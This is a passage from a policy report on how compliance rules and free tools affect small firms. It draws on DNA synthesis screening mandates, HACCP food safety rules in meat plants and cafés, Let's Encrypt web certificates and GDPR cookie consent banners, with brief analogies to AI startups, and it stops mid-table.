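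Customer requirements can lead suppliers to adopt screening tools. One German supplier began using a premium tool, even though free ones were available, because it feared losing customers who wanted to qualify for American research grants. Those grants required recipients to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen. Similarly, in Britain, more than half of the certified micro firms in Pye Tait's survey had first sought Cyber Essentials because a contract or customer required it.

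Partial adoption may also do less good here than in computer security, where a certified firm gains some protection whatever other firms do. The Institute for Progress describes a mathematical model of how risk falls as more suppliers screen. In the model, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% made little difference, and the benefit grew quickly only after 50–60%. The think tank therefore aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030. The target is a share of companies, so the consortium's 80% share of the market does not meet it. The guide's writers work at Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, and the model's results depend on their assumptions about how attackers behave.

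### Why some suppliers want a mandate

*Competitive Compliance* argues that American law should require every supplier to screen. Two of its three writers work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that endorsed a bill that would require this, as Rocco reports in *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*. The third works at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

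Their main economic argument is that a uniform rule protects companies that already comply. Suppose two suppliers can each make a gene for $100, and screening adds $14. If only one screens, it must charge $14 more than its rival or accept $14 less profit. If the law makes both screen, each still pays the $14, but the careful supplier no longer loses customers to a rival that skips screening. A penalty for skipping had the same effect in the earlier example of two startups deciding whether to test.

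Hovde and colleagues also argue that a mandate would make screening cheaper. Nearly all the suppliers and scientists they interviewed said that the biggest burden was not knowing what counted as "good enough" screening. Suppliers worried about spending more than their competitors, and scientists lost time working out which documents would get a flagged order approved. Clear criteria would reduce both problems. A guaranteed market might also attract more companies to make screening tools, and competition among them would lower prices.

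Mandatory rules are not always clear, however. A stricter American standard was due to take effect on 13 October 2026, but Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote on 2 October that the promised guidance had still not appeared. The lack of guidance is probably worse for a small supplier than for one with its own biosecurity team.

Hovde and colleagues base their figure for the benefits to society on a British study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. The study estimated that mandatory screening in the UK would produce about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, mainly by making pandemics and other biological disasters less likely. The Institute for Progress gives the net benefit as £150 million a year over 20 years. If both figures use the same totals, costs would be about £60 million a year and benefits £210 million, and the mandate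 would break even if the benefits were 71% smaller than estimated.

Nobody can check this estimate against past attacks with synthetic DNA, because none are known. The result depends on how likely such a disaster is and how much screening would reduce the risk. Most of the £3.50 benefit also goes to the rest of society, not to the supplier that spends the £1. The study therefore supports a mandate or a subsidy but gives a supplier little reason to screen voluntarily.

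### Cost, large companies and suppliers abroad

Hovde and colleagues argue that small suppliers could afford a screening mandate because free tools exist, screening is a small share of costs for suppliers of specialised DNA, and many suppliers already screen in order to serve researchers with federal grants. This is convincing for sequence checks but weaker for customer checks, where a human reviewer can still cost as much as a fifth of the price of a cheap order. They also suggest that screening may be more cost-effective in the United States than in Britain because larger American companies can spread fixed costs over more orders. If so, small American suppliers are at the same disadvantage as small British ones.

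Large companies might also use regulation to keep out new competitors, as critics say of AI rules. Mehta and Hopkins take this risk seriously because established suppliers have more capacity to comply, but Hovde and colleagues consider it unlikely. About four companies control much of the bulk DNA market, and their economies of scale already deter newcomers far more than screening does. Dozens of smaller suppliers compete in areas where the large ones do less well, such as very long or complex sequences.

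Hovde and colleagues add that startups often work so closely with their customers that they know who is ordering what and why. If the final rules allow it, these startups could document this briefly instead of building an automated system. In June 2026, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* announced an open letter calling for mandatory screening, whose signatories included leaders of American DNA manufacturers. Their support fits either explanation, since a company that already screens would gain if its competitors had to screen too, and also if smaller rivals found the rule hard to meet.

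Mehta and Hopkins would reduce the risk through public standards and more independent screening services, so that small suppliers could buy screening if they cannot build their own. They warn against requiring such services before there are enough of them. Zakaria and colleagues also worry that suppliers that have never screened may give up if the first requirement assumes advanced methods. They would begin with a basic sequence check, simple identity checks, records and a named person to handle suspicious orders, and add harder requirements later.

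A law that covered only American manufacturers would encourage more American biotechnology companies to buy DNA from abroad. Researchers told Hovde and colleagues that these companies already buy cheap bulk DNA from China, and increasingly so. The proposed solution is a law that covers everyone who sells to American customers, wherever the DNA comes from. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers make 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, so few large exporters could ignore such a rule.

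Some Chinese suppliers appear ready for it. Two of the major ones, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, take part in the consortium. But by early 2026 only one Chinese company had declared that it followed the American government's voluntary screening framework, according to Hovde and colleagues. A rule for the American market would also not affect suppliers that sell only to customers elsewhere, and these include many that African researchers use.

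### Rules in the United States, Britain and the European Union

American rules apply mainly to buyers who receive public money. The first version, described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, required researchers to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework as a condition of federal life sciences funding. Suppliers could simply declare that they followed it. According to the Institute for Progress, independent tests later found that some suppliers that claimed to screen did not screen well enough.

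On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced it with a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main changes. Suppliers to federally funded researchers must use a screening tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify their customers' identities, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test both the tools and the suppliers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

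The policy gives small suppliers some of the clarity they asked for, since NIST will write the standards and maintain the list of sequences of concern. But NIST's duties depend on available funding. In the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), the Stanford biologist Drew Endy says NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, also cited in the report, expects the policy to create a huge amount of work for biosafety officers at research institutions.

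The policy does not cover suppliers with only private customers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, argues that these suppliers have little reason to take on the cost of screening and that only Congress can close the gap. The main Senate bill is S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Republican Tom Cotton introduced with Democrat Amy Klobuchar in January 2026. It would cover all suppliers that sell to American customers and subject their screening to audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

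S. 3741 went to the Senate's commerce committee. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) shows a similar House bill, introduced in August, also in committee. Neither bill had become law by mid-November, and both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in January 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the sponsors to combine the bills and aim to pass the result early in the next Congress.

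Britain published guidance in October 2024 that covers both sequence and customer checks, but compliance is voluntary. The Institute for Progress reports that the British government has since named mandatory screening a priority.

The European Commission went further in December 2025 by proposing a Biotech Act, which would make screening compulsory for businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the European Union. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5% of their annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027.

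The European proposal would cap the fine for a company with €1 million in revenue at €50,000. S. 3741 would allow a civil penalty of up to $750,000 for a company of any size, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. For a supplier with $1 million in annual revenue, that would be three-quarters of the year's revenue.

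## Food safety plans in small kitchens and meat plants

Food businesses have long worked under the kind of mandate that some DNA suppliers want. In the United States and Europe, the law requires even very small firms to control the hazards in their food. Regulators have offered these firms extra time to comply, model plans and ready-made instructions.

The usual method for planning food safety is hazard analysis and critical control points, or HACCP. A business works out where its food could become dangerous, chooses the steps at which it can prevent this, and checks those steps during production. Testing only the finished food would miss any contamination outside the sample.

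### One undercooked chicken

The table applies the seven principles in the *Guidebook for the Preparation of HACCP Plans* (2021) to a café that roasts chicken breasts for lunch. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) wrote the guidebook for small meat and poultry plants. The temperature limit follows British guidance.

| Principle | What the café does |
|---|---|
| Analyse the hazards | It notes that raw chicken can carry salmonella, which survives if the middle stays undercooked |
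| Identify critical control points | It picks roasting, because no later step will kill the bacteria |
| Set critical limits | The thickest part must stay at 75°C or more for 30 seconds |
| Monitor | The cook puts a clean probe thermometer into the largest piece of each batch |
| Correct | If the probe shows 68°C, the batch goes back in the oven, the cook measures again, and the owner looks for the cause |
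| Verify | Each week the owner tests the thermometer in iced water and reads through the records |
| Keep records | The cook writes down the time, the temperature and any correction |

The daily check takes about a minute. The first three rows are harder, because someone has to know which bacteria matter and what kills them. Most of that knowledge is the same for every café, so it is part of the common cost C in the earlier formula. The daily check is part of the specific cost L, and so is finding out that this oven has a cold corner.

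### The American rule of 1996

In 1992 and 1993, contaminated hamburgers from Jack in the Box restaurants killed four children. FSIS, which had mainly inspected carcasses for visible defects, began to focus on bacteria. In July 1996 it issued *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems; Final Rule*, which required every meat and poultry plant to write and follow a HACCP plan. The rule also required all plants to have written cleaning procedures and slaughter plants to test for *E. coli*, while FSIS itself tested some raw products for salmonella.

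The deadline for HACCP plans depended on plant size. Plants with more than 500 employees had until January 1998, and those with 10 to 500 had until January 1999. Very small plants, with fewer than ten employees or less than $2.5 million in annual sales, had until January 2000. The cleaning and *E. coli* requirements applied to plants of all sizes from January 1997, though those with very low output had to take samples for only part of the year.

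Despite the delay for small plants, most of the meat supply came under the rule first, because large plants accounted for 75% of slaughter production, according to FSIS's *Key Facts* (1996). Phasing in rules by size would protect people less well in an industry where small firms cause much of the harm, a problem that also affects size-based duties in AI law.

FSIS promised small plants 13 model plans, a guidebook and demonstration projects, and required only one trained person per plant. Each model plan contains a worked example with a product description, a flow diagram, a hazard analysis and a finished plan. But the guidebook warns that the models "are not designed to be used as is". A plant must adapt them to its own products and show that its controls work. Trade associations and FSIS had substantially different expectations about how plants should use the documents. A small plant presumably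 wants assurance that an inspector will accept a plan based on the model, and a worked example does not guarantee that.

### What compliance cost, by size of plant

The best cost figures come from *Meat and Poultry Plants' Food Safety Investments* (Ollinger, Moore and Chandran, 2004), a survey by the Department of Agriculture's research service. Of 1,725 plants whose main business was producing meat or poultry, 996 responded. The table compares the smallest and largest fifths of plants in each industry, in cents per pound of output. One-off costs cover all spending on buildings, equipment and planning since 1996.

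| Type of plant | Yearly cost, smallest | Yearly cost, largest | One-off cost, smallest | One-off cost, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle slaughter | 2.3 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| Hog slaughter | 1.6 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| Poultry slaughter | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Cooked meat, no slaughter | 1.8 | 0.5 | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| Raw meat, no slaughter | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

The smallest plants paid about three to six times as much per pound each year as the largest, but far less in total. The smallest cattle plants produced an average of 186,000 pounds of meat a year, and the largest 260 million. Multiplying these by each group's total cost per pound gives roughly $1,900 a year for a small plant and $780,000 for a large one. The large plant therefore paid about 400 times as much as the small one, whereas it would have paid the same amount if the cost were purely fixed and 1,400 times as much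 if the cost were proportional to output.

The rule's extra work takes up a larger share of staff time in very small plants. Muth (2002), an economist who evaluated the rule for FSIS, reports that managers of large processing plants put the extra work at about 2% of their labour hours. Smaller plants typically added one or two hours a day to an existing employee's job. In a plant with nine people working eight-hour days, that is 1.4–2.8% of all hours, much like the large plants. In a plant with three people, it is 4–8%.

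Ollinger and Mueller (2003), in *Managing for Safer Food*, found instead that cleaning and process controls took up about the same share of costs in large and small plants. But their data came from before the 1996 rule, when the work was mostly sanitation. A bigger plant has more to clean but doesn't necessarily need a much longer written plan, which may explain why the newer requirements weighed more on small plants. Hooker, Nayga and Siebert (2002), in *The Impact of HACCP on Costs and Product Exit*, also found higher compliance costs at very small plants, even after allowing for scale.

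FSIS had expected the rule to cost the industry $76–89 million a year. Ollinger and colleagues estimated actual yearly costs of $380 million, plus $570 million in long-term investment. FSIS's figure was lower partly because it left out the wages of workers whom plants needed to hire. Anyone who budgets for a baseline standard could make the same mistake by including the cost of preparing documents but not the wages of the staff who carry out the procedures in them.

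Not all small plants could pass these costs on. The largest plants set the price of ordinary products such as boxed beef, and their costs had barely risen. A very small plant selling beef cut to order might add two or three cents a pound to its price. Ollinger and colleagues expected mid-sized plants to struggle most, because they were too small to match the largest plants' costs and too large to rely on special orders.

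### Whether small plants closed

*Exit of Meat Slaughter Plants During Implementation of the PR/HACCP Regulations* (Muth, Karns and colleagues, 2002) compared federally inspected red-meat slaughter plants before and during the rule's introduction. The first period runs from 1993 to 1996 and the second from 1996 to early 2000. Because the second is longer, the last two columns give yearly rates, assuming periods of three and four years.

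| Size of plant | Exits, 1993–96 | Exits, 1996–2000 | Per year, before | Per year, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 12.5% | 19.9% | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| Small | 16.4% | 17.0% | 5.8% | 4.6% |
| Large | 3.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.4% |

Only very small plants left at a faster yearly rate than before. By early 2000, 121 of the 609 had left, compared with about 99 if the old rate had continued. Some of the 121 may not have closed, because the count includes plants that switched to state inspection or slaughtered fewer than one animal a week. Another 79 very small plants entered, up from 50 in the earlier period. Muth and colleagues credit the strong economy for many of these entries, and it may also have kept some struggling plants open.

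Their statistical model found that very small and small plants were much more likely to exit than large ones, after allowing for age, location and other differences. But the model covers only the years when the rule was being introduced, and small firms often close more readily than large ones without any new law. To address this, Muth, Wohlgenant and Karns (2007), in *Did the Pathogen Reduction and Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points Regulation*, compared the periods before, during and after the introduction. Very small and small meat slaughter plants were more likely to exit during the introduction than before it, but less likely afterwards. This may mean that the rule hastened closures that would soon have happened anyway. The rule had little effect on exits among poultry slaughter plants during the introduction but may have had some later.

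The effect also seems to have been limited to slaughter plants. *Explaining Plant Exit in the U.S. Meat and Poultry Industries* compares 1,200 slaughter plants with 4,300 that only processed meat, and finds that plant size did not affect exit among the processors. Across all federally inspected plants, Muth found that openings of very small plants rose by more than closures did, and the total stayed fairly stable.

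Many smaller plants stopped making speciality, seasonal and ethnic products because they did not want to write a separate plan for each, a loss that closure counts do not include. A large plant that makes one product in huge volumes needs only one plan. Similarly, a startup that sells five small AI products could pay the adaptation cost five times, even if its revenue is no higher than that of a startup with one product.

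### Cleaner meat, and who deserves the credit

Before the rule, a national survey found salmonella on about 20% of chicken carcasses, and FSIS made that figure its limit. The share fell to around 10% in the first years of testing under the rule, but had risen to about 16% by 2005. The figures from this testing are only a rough guide to the national average, because FSIS designed the tests to check individual plants. About 30% of plants told Ollinger and colleagues that their products now kept for longer, and only 1% said they kept for less time. Recalls rose, but mainly because FSIS was testing more often and with more sensitive methods.

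The effect on illness is less certain. Ollinger and Mueller calculated that health care savings would be more than twice the rule's cost, but they assumed the rule would cut foodborne illness by 20%. Cases are also hard to trace because a sick customer may not know that food was the cause, which meal it was, or who produced the meat.

The legal duty probably accounts for most of the adoption. In the 1980s, FSIS offered plants a voluntary programme called Total Quality Control, in which they monitored their own control points in return for more flexibility and lower inspection fees. Only about 5% joined. After 1996, every plant needed a plan to stay in business. The model plans may have made that duty cheaper to meet, but FSIS offered them to all plants at once, so there is no comparison group without them.

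Large buyers had also begun to demand safer meat. The industry spent $360 million on safety equipment and other investments that the rule did not require. The Economic Research Service's *Weighing Incentives for Food Safety in Meat and Poultry* links buyers' contracts to higher standards in equipment, testing and cleaning. The fall in salmonella could therefore have come from the plans, the government's tests, buyers' demands or some combination.

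It is unclear whether small plants followed their plans properly. Muth and colleagues' interviews suggest that the smallest plants thought the rule required fewer changes than larger plants did, perhaps because their operations were simpler or because they missed something. Ollinger and Mueller found that, before the rule, only small slaughter plants could improve their chances of staying in business by doing sanitation work badly. They also projected that a plant with twice the average number of poorly performed HACCP tasks would save about $500,000, and warned that FSIS might have to enforce the rule more strictly. Yet according to its notice *HACCP Systems Validation*, FSIS did not plan to start verifying that plants met all the requirements for proving their controls worked until 2016, when the rule was almost twenty years old.

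### A pack that does the analysis in advance

Since January 2006, European law has required nearly all food businesses to have procedures based on HACCP. Many café owners had neither the time nor the training to write a plan. Britain's Food Standards Agency therefore produced *Safer Food, Better Business*, a free pack for small caterers in which specialists had already done the hazard analysis.

The pack replaces the analysis with "safe methods", mostly grouped under cross-contamination, cleaning, chilling and cooking. Each sheet explains what to do and why, with space for the owner to note how the kitchen does it. For chicken, the cook checks that the thickest part is piping hot with no pink meat, and that the juices are clear. A thermometer can confirm that the method works, but the cook does not have to log every batch.

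A diary replaces most of the records. Staff sign each day to confirm that they did the opening and closing checks and followed the safe methods, and they write down only what went wrong and how they dealt with it. Every four weeks, the owner reviews the diary for recurring problems. A café that roasts six batches a day, 300 days a year, would need 1,800 temperature entries under the HACCP plan above. With the diary, it would need 300 signatures and a few notes. But an empty page can mean either that nothing went wrong or that nobody looked, much like a blank under "known incidents" in the AI Agent Index.

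The evaluations are weaker evidence than the American cost studies. They mainly cover whether businesses used the pack and what owners and inspectors thought of it, so they can show adoption but not fewer illnesses. The agency also paid local councils to coach owners in using the pack, inspectors encouraged its use, and the law required some kind of written procedure. An owner who began to keep a diary could have been responding to any of these. The pack can reasonably be credited with the short, standard form of the records, since the law did not prescribe one. But owners probably kept records at all more because of the law and the inspector. To measure what coaching adds, councils could give some kitchens the pack alone and others the pack with coaching, then send inspectors who do not know which kitchens were coached.

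### Owners who wait for the inspector

In *Enforced Self-Regulation, Prescription, and Conceptions of Compliance within Small Businesses* (2005), Robyn Fairman and Charlotte Yapp found that owners of small British businesses often took compliance with food safety law to mean doing what the inspector had told them to do. They did not keep searching for hazards between visits, and could sincerely believe that they complied once they had followed the last inspector's instructions. A second article, from 2006, identified three barriers to compliance: owners lacked knowledge of the law, motivation to deal with it, and trust in the law and its inspectors. Borley (2022), in *Regulation as an opportunity for learning and small business development*, likewise traces many small firms' difficulties to low awareness and misunderstanding of what the law requires.

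This is a problem for HACCP, which depends on a business examining its own work. Such an owner can act on "check that the juices run clear" more easily than on "identify your hazards". Fairman and Yapp's findings therefore support specific instructions, backed by visits, over open-ended self-assessment. They also suggest that sending out a pack is not enough, because many owners will act on it only when an inspector tells them to. However, the research concerns how owners think and behave, and does not show that specific instructions reduce illness.

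When a business relies on inspectors, a fault that appears the day after a visit can last until the next one. If the inspector overlooks a hazard, the owner may take the silence as approval. Faults can also persist between annual Cyber Essentials certifications, although applicants at least have to answer every question themselves.

The main objection to set methods is that they cover only the hazards their writers expected. If the café starts bottling its own garlic in oil, the bacterium that causes botulism can grow there without air, and a cook who follows every chicken instruction will not notice. Set methods can also reject safe food. Chicken held at 60°C for 45 minutes is about as safe as chicken held at 70°C for two minutes, but it may look pink and fail the pack's check.

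Open-ended analysis would identify the garlic as a hazard only if the owner knew enough to ask about it. In the American plants, some small firms dropped their unusual products because they had to analyse each product separately, which also removed the hazards. A better arrangement is to use set methods for ordinary work and list the changes that require expert advice, such as bottling, vacuum packing or cooking at low temperatures. A startup with a children's chatbot could run a fixed set of questions before each release, and ask a specialist for a new analysis whenever it gave the chatbot a memory or let it send messages. Only firms with unusual products would then pay for the extra analysis.

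## Free web certificates and cookie consent tools

A café with a ready-made food safety pack still needs a cook to check the chicken, but software can sometimes do the equivalent work without help from a small firm's staff. Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues web certificates, comes close to doing this. Cookie consent tools, which ask visitors whether a website may track them, have also spread widely, but many websites set them up in ways that defeat their purpose.

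### What a web certificate does, and what it used to cost

When a browser loads a page without encryption, anyone who controls part of the network between the browser and the site can read or change the page. HTTPS prevents this by encrypting the connection, but only if the browser has connected to the real site. The browser checks this using a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's domain name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the domain, and browsers accept signatures only from authorities they trust.

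Before Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015, the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one domain, with prices ranging from $69 to $399. The average comes from *Let's Encrypt* (2019), by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, several of whom founded the service.

The labor of getting and installing a certificate could cost a small site more than the certificate itself. Someone had to create a key, prove control of the domain by hand, wait for the certificate authority's reply and change the server's settings. Installation alone often took administrators over an hour, and they had to repeat the job every year or so. About 20% of trusted certificates lapsed before their owners renewed them. In 2013, only 45% of certificates on web servers were configured correctly.

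Let's Encrypt automated the whole process. For a bakery's website, it usually works like this:

1. Software on the bakery's server opens an account with Let's Encrypt and orders a certificate for the bakery's domain.
2. Let's Encrypt replies with a random string of characters.
3. The software puts a file containing that string at a set address on the bakery's site.
4. Let's Encrypt fetches the file. If the string matches, the applicant almost certainly controls the site, although an attacker who can redirect network traffic could cheat.
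5. The software sends the site's public key, and Let's Encrypt returns a signed certificate.
6. The software installs the certificate, and orders a new one before it expires after 90 days.

The founders of Let's Encrypt chose a 90-day certificate lifetime partly to encourage automatic renewal, since few people would want to renew by hand every quarter. The automation seems to work. In early 2019, 2.2% of the popular sites using Let's Encrypt had an expired certificate, compared with 3.9% of all HTTPS sites.

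The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, spent about $3 million in 2018. In January 2019 its certificates covered 155 million domain names, so the shared cost, C/n in the earlier formula, was about two cents per name. If a hosting company runs the software, the bakery's own costs, L and a, are also close to zero. By contrast, free DNA screening software still requires staff to review flagged orders.

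Five organisations paid for the free certificate service before it had any users. They included Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and IdenTrust, an established certificate authority. IdenTrust also vouched for the new certificates, so existing browsers accepted them immediately. A rival scheme called DANE required changes to browsers, which browser makers had no reason to make while no sites used it. Sites, in turn, had no reason to adopt it without browser support.

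### How far encryption spread among small sites

Encrypted browsing grew quickly over the same years. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of page loads in Google's Chrome browser that used HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, and has changed little since. In Firefox, the worldwide share rose from below 30% to about 80% in roughly five years and then levelled off, according to ISRG's *10 years* (2025).

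In January 2026, 60.7% of websites used Let's Encrypt, according to W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Let’s Encrypt for websites* (2026). Let's Encrypt now issues ten million certificates on many days, but this count overstates how many sites use it, because each site needs at least four certificates a year.

Page loads reveal little about small sites because large sites get so many of the visits. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016) studied the first year of Let's Encrypt and found that 98% of the domains with its certificates were outside the million most popular. Nearly all domains are outside the top million, so this doesn't show that the service favoured small sites. By September 2016, about 6.4% of the top million had at least one Let's Encrypt certificate, compared with 2% of all domains. Popular sites were therefore about three times as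 likely as sites overall to have tried the service, though some used it only for minor parts of their sites.

Later data fit the claim better. In January 2019, Let's Encrypt supplied certificates for 5% of the thousand most popular HTTPS sites and 35% of the top million. Its share was 58% across all the active domain names that Aas and colleagues found in public certificate records.

### The free tool, the defaults and the warnings

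Much of this growth came from hosting companies, which run websites for their owners. In January 2016, Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, accounted for nearly two-thirds of all domains with Let's Encrypt certificates. By September, Automattic, the French host OVH and the online shop platform Shopify together accounted for 47% of them. More than 90% of the certified domains at hosting companies were on shared servers, the cheapest kind, where Aertsen and colleagues would have least expected encryption.

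By 2019, the largest hosts that switched encryption on for every customer accounted for 34% of the domain names with Let's Encrypt certificates. Most owners of these sites probably never made a decision about encryption. A few companies adopted it for millions of small sites, whereas Cyber Essentials depends on persuading each owner separately.

Hosts could afford these defaults because the certificates were free. At $69 per certificate, a host with a million sites would owe $69 million a year before any bulk discount. It would also have to handle a payment for each certificate, or charge its customers, who could refuse.

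Browser warnings also gave site owners a reason to get a certificate, even at the old price, because visitors could otherwise see "Not secure" when they logged in. In early 2017, just after Chrome and Firefox began warning people on unencrypted pages that asked for information such as passwords, the security news site Threatpost named the warnings as a contributor to the growth of HTTPS.

These changes overlapped, and nobody ran an experiment to separate their effects, though the dates help a little. Automattic's customers got their certificates about a year before the warnings of early 2017, so the warnings cannot have prompted those customers. But encryption was also rising before Let's Encrypt could have had much effect. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), citing the service's statistics, puts Firefox's HTTPS traffic at 39% at the start of 2016, when the service had been open for a month,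 which is well above ISRG's undated starting point of "below 30%".

Aas and colleagues also followed about 141,000 sites that stayed among the top million from 2015 to 2019. The number without encryption fell by 41,780, from 62,142 to 20,362. Only 30,229 of the sites used Let's Encrypt in 2019. Even if all of those were new to encryption, at least 28% of the newly encrypted sites must have had certificates from another issuer. Let's Encrypt was therefore only part of the cause for popular sites. It probably mattered more for small sites on cheap hosting, where it made it possible for hosts to encrypt sites by default.

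Some sites did not adopt HTTPS even when certificates were free. Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits in Chrome and found that many could switch without much difficulty but had never given it any attention. In October 2025, the Chrome team announced that from October 2026 the browser would by default ask users for permission before first opening any public site without HTTPS.

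Encryption protects people only against interception. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites now use HTTPS, many with certificates from Let's Encrypt. The certificate shows that the visitor has reached the domain in the address bar, but a fraudster can control a domain as easily as a legitimate business can.

### What the GDPR cost businesses

Cookie consent tools arose because European law requires websites to get consent before storing tracking cookies, small files that let companies recognise the same browser again. This requirement predates the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018 and set a stricter standard for consent. The GDPR also changed much else about how firms handle personal data, and economists have measured some of the costs.

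Rebecca Janssen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 for their 2022 paper *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They estimate that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the entry of new ones fell by half. This suggests a heavy burden on small developers, but these figures count apps rather than firms. A developer can withdraw one app and keep the rest, and some of the lost apps may have had hardly any users. GDPR also took effect for every developer with European users at the same time, which makes its effect harder to separate from other changes in the store.

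*Privacy and Market Concentration*, a 2023 article by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, covers more than 27,000 websites and the outside vendors they used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after the GDPR took effect, sites used 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, and market concentration among vendors rose by 17%. Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, though the effect lasted among advertising vendors. A rule can therefore hurt small suppliers if their customers believe that a well-known supplier is safer.

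*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, by Mert Demirer and colleagues, compares European and American customers of a large cloud-computing company. After the GDPR, the European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms and did 15% less data processing. They calculate that the law had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data. This figure is an average, so it does not show whether small firms paid more. None of these results gives compliance costs by firm size, as the figures for Cyber Essentials and the American meat plants do.

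### Consent banners that leave out the choice

European law requires that consent be given freely and through a clear action, and that refusing be as easy as agreeing. Many websites collect consent through a consent management platform, a tool from an outside vendor. The tool's script checks the visitor's location and looks for an earlier choice. If it finds none, it shows a banner, records the answer and passes it to the advertising companies the site works with.

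*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) analysed archived copies of 11,364 websites aimed at 30 European countries. The share using a cookie consent tool rose from 11.6% in 2018 to 40.3% in 2024.

Substantive compliance was much rarer. In September 2019, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, used a program to collect banners from the 10,000 most visited websites in Britain. They found 680 that used one of the five leading tools, and checked each for three minimum conditions:

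- The visitor consents by a clear action, such as clicking a button. Scrolling or staying on the site does not count.
- Rejecting all tracking takes no more clicks than accepting it.
- No optional box is ticked in advance.

Only 80 of the 680 sites (11.8%) met all three. Half had no button to reject everything, and 56% pre-ticked optional boxes. The true rate of legal compliance must have been lower, because the program did not check the wording of the banner or the size and colour of the buttons.

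The sample consists of popular sites, so it does not show how small firms behaved. But many of these sites could have afforded to change a setting, which suggests that lack of money was not the main explanation.

Website owners have a motive to leave the setting alone. Nouwens and colleagues asked 40 people in the United States to install a browser extension that inserted consent banners into their normal browsing. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by 22–23 percentage points. Most participants were students, so the exact figure may not apply elsewhere. But *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) also found that people tend to refuse data collection when they have a workable way to do so. For a site with 100,000 visitors a month, a gain of 22 points would let it track 22,000 more people for advertisers.

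News sites, many of which depend on advertising, did especially badly. For *Circumvention by design* (2020), Soe, Nordberg and colleagues examined 300 consent notices from these sites by hand. According to the review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), 297 used "dark patterns", designs that steer or trick people into a choice.

Even a banner that looks fair can mishandle consent in ways that visitors would need technical skill to notice. Nouwens and colleagues cite research by Matte, Bielova and Santos, who found that 12.3% of 1,426 sites sent a consent signal before the visitor had chosen anything. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) cites other studies in which sites kept collecting data after people had refused.

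### What later audits found

Banners have improved since. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout the study by Dimova and colleagues, the share offering both an accept and a reject option rose from 2.9% in 2018 to 30.7% in 2024. These figures are not directly comparable with the 11.8%, because they cover different sites and only one requirement. The method also missed almost half of the banners the researchers found by hand in a sample of 500 sites.

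The results for 2024 differ widely by tool:

| Source of the banner | Sites with a reject option |
|---|---|
| Cookiebot | 55.2% |
| OneTrust | 49.2% |
| The site's own design, with no outside tool | 26.7% |
| Cookies Consent | 13.4% |

Sites that used Cookies Consent, a free, open-source tool, did worse than sites with no consent tool, but the tool may not be the cause. Its share of sites with a consent tool fell from just over half in 2018 to only 6% by 2024. The sites still using it may be ones whose owners installed a banner when the law took effect and never looked at it again.

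Dimova and colleagues conclude that website owners drove most of the improvement in cookie banners, and that the tools' vendors did little. Banners that used an outside tool improved at a similar pace to those that didn't. No major vendor moved all its customers to a compliant design, although vendors control the default settings and could have stopped supporting the worst designs.

Enforcement against website owners had clearer effects. In December 2021 the French regulator, CNIL, penalised Google and Meta for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. Dimova and colleagues report that 16% more French websites complied by March 2022, and a further 22% by September. Neither CNIL's written recommendation of January 2020 nor the end of its grace period in March 2021 had produced a similar jump. After the campaign group noyb brought complaints against 500 sites that used OneTrust, 42% of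 the sites fixed their faults within about three months.

The comparison between countries is less clear. Compliance was higher where regulators had published guidance (a correlation of 0.62) and where they had brought more cases (0.42). But Denmark had the highest compliance, 61%, with no recorded fines, and Slovakia reached 43% with no recorded cases or guidance. Countries that publish guidance may also have already cared more about privacy. One of the study's five authors, Vincent Toubiana, works at CNIL, which has an interest in showing that regulators matter.

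### Why certificates worked better than banners

Both tools are easy to install, and both became common. What differs is what happens when a site gets it wrong.

| | Web certificate | Consent banner |
|---|---|---|
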